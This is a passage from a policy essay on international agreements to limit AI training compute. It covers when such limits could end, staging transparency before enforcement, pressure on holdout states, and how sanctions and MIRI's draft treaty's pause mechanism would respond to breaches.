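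Restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the players expecting to meet again, and a fixed end date weakens that expectation. Finke warns that developers who thought the limits would lapse could spend the last years preparing. Better training methods would also weaken a compute limit while it was in force. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, a run at the limit would achieve after five years what now takes 243 times as much computation.

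A condition based on evidence would be more accurate but open to manipulation. If the test were an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Companies that wanted to end the limits would concentrate on whatever the test measured. MIRI's draft suggests combining several conditions, including years of demonstrated success at making AI systems safe, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

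Under common security, passing a technical test would not be enough to justify relaxing the limits. Even if experts agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, China might still fear an American system that was fully under American control. The two governments would have to relax the limits together or build superintelligence jointly. Under cooperative security, inspections would continue as the limits rose, so that each party could see what the others were doing with their new freedom. A collective security agreement has less reason to end, because a safe technology can still be useful to an aggressor.

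### Transparency first, enforcement last

Some of these conflicts would be milder if governments could accept a proposal in stages. Scher and his colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement as political support grows. They note that arms control has usually developed this way.

Europe's experience partly supports mixed proposals. Carnegie Quarterly traces Europe's cooperative security measures to modest beginnings in the Helsinki Accords of 1975. Binding limits on conventional forces followed fifteen years later, after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Early transparency may have helped, but it did not produce the limits by itself, and the system never had an enforcement body that could keep Russia in it.

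Disclosing information in stages helps only if the early disclosures reassure the other side without helping it much in an attack. A government that expects a later stage to authorise strikes will be careful about what it reveals now, because its rival will still have that information. Talks could therefore begin with testing methods and national chip totals, and leave precise locations until both sides have accepted limits and promised to protect declared sites. Each stage should also be worth having even if the next one never happens.

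There is less time for this sequencing with AI than there was with tanks. Scher and his colleagues point out that as training methods improve, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters to get the same protection. At the same threefold rate, their threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and about two after the second. Sequencing is therefore a good way to deal with mistrust if the stages take months, or if some limits take effect early. Spending several years on transparency alone could make the later limits impossible to enforce.

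*Under the gun*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recommends a different order. It argues that Europeans should rearm first to remove Russia's relative military superiority, and that Moscow would then be willing to discuss limits. It also warns that states create distrust when they observe transparency agreements selectively. Rearming first can make sense for a weaker side that has nothing to bargain with. But in AI, building up first would itself bring the danger closer, so it is a poor way to prepare for a halt.

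### Separate rules for rivals and holdouts

Another reply is to combine reassurance between the main rivals with pressure on states that stay outside. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* distinguishes arms control within a particular rivalry from more general agreements, and a proposal can contain both. For example, the United States and China could inspect each other and avoid threats, while jointly refusing to sell chips to any country that continued the banned work.

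Joint pressure on a holdout works when the holdout is weak and neither the United States nor China protects it. If the holdout were an American ally, Beijing might suspect Washington of using it to continue the race in secret. Both governments would have to apply the same test to every outsider and let outsiders join on fair terms. The Chayeses warned in the Brookings volume that cooperative security could not work if more than half the world felt "threatened and victimized" by unfair policies. A ban that let the two rivals alone decide when they could resume AI development would invite that reaction.

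The separation no longer holds if one of the rivals leaves the agreement, because few governments would believe a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres. To deter those two countries from leaving, the proposal has to rely on something else, such as releasing the other side from its limits.

### Sanctions as a last resort

The Chayeses put explanation and persuasion before punishment, which eases the conflict between blame and reassurance. They thought "some combination of art and collective muscle", in Carnegie Quarterly's phrase, would be enough for an "obdurate violator". This order suits accidents, disputes over the rules, and dangers that develop slowly, like the rebuilding of a tank force.

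With AI, the steps for responding to a breach may take longer than the breach itself. If a state could build a data centre in four months, and explanations, inspections and diplomacy took three, sanctions would have only a month to work before training could begin, and an embargo usually needs much longer.

A temporary halt would give persuasion more time. Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, the technical body can order a pause in a monitored training run that shows worrying abilities or behaviour, until the body considers the run safe to continue. It can do this without accusing anyone, and an innocent developer loses only some time. This works for runs that inspectors know about, provided neither the United States nor China vetoes the order. Other governments have to find a hidden run early enough to act, and they cannot spend months on persuasion if the run is close to completion.
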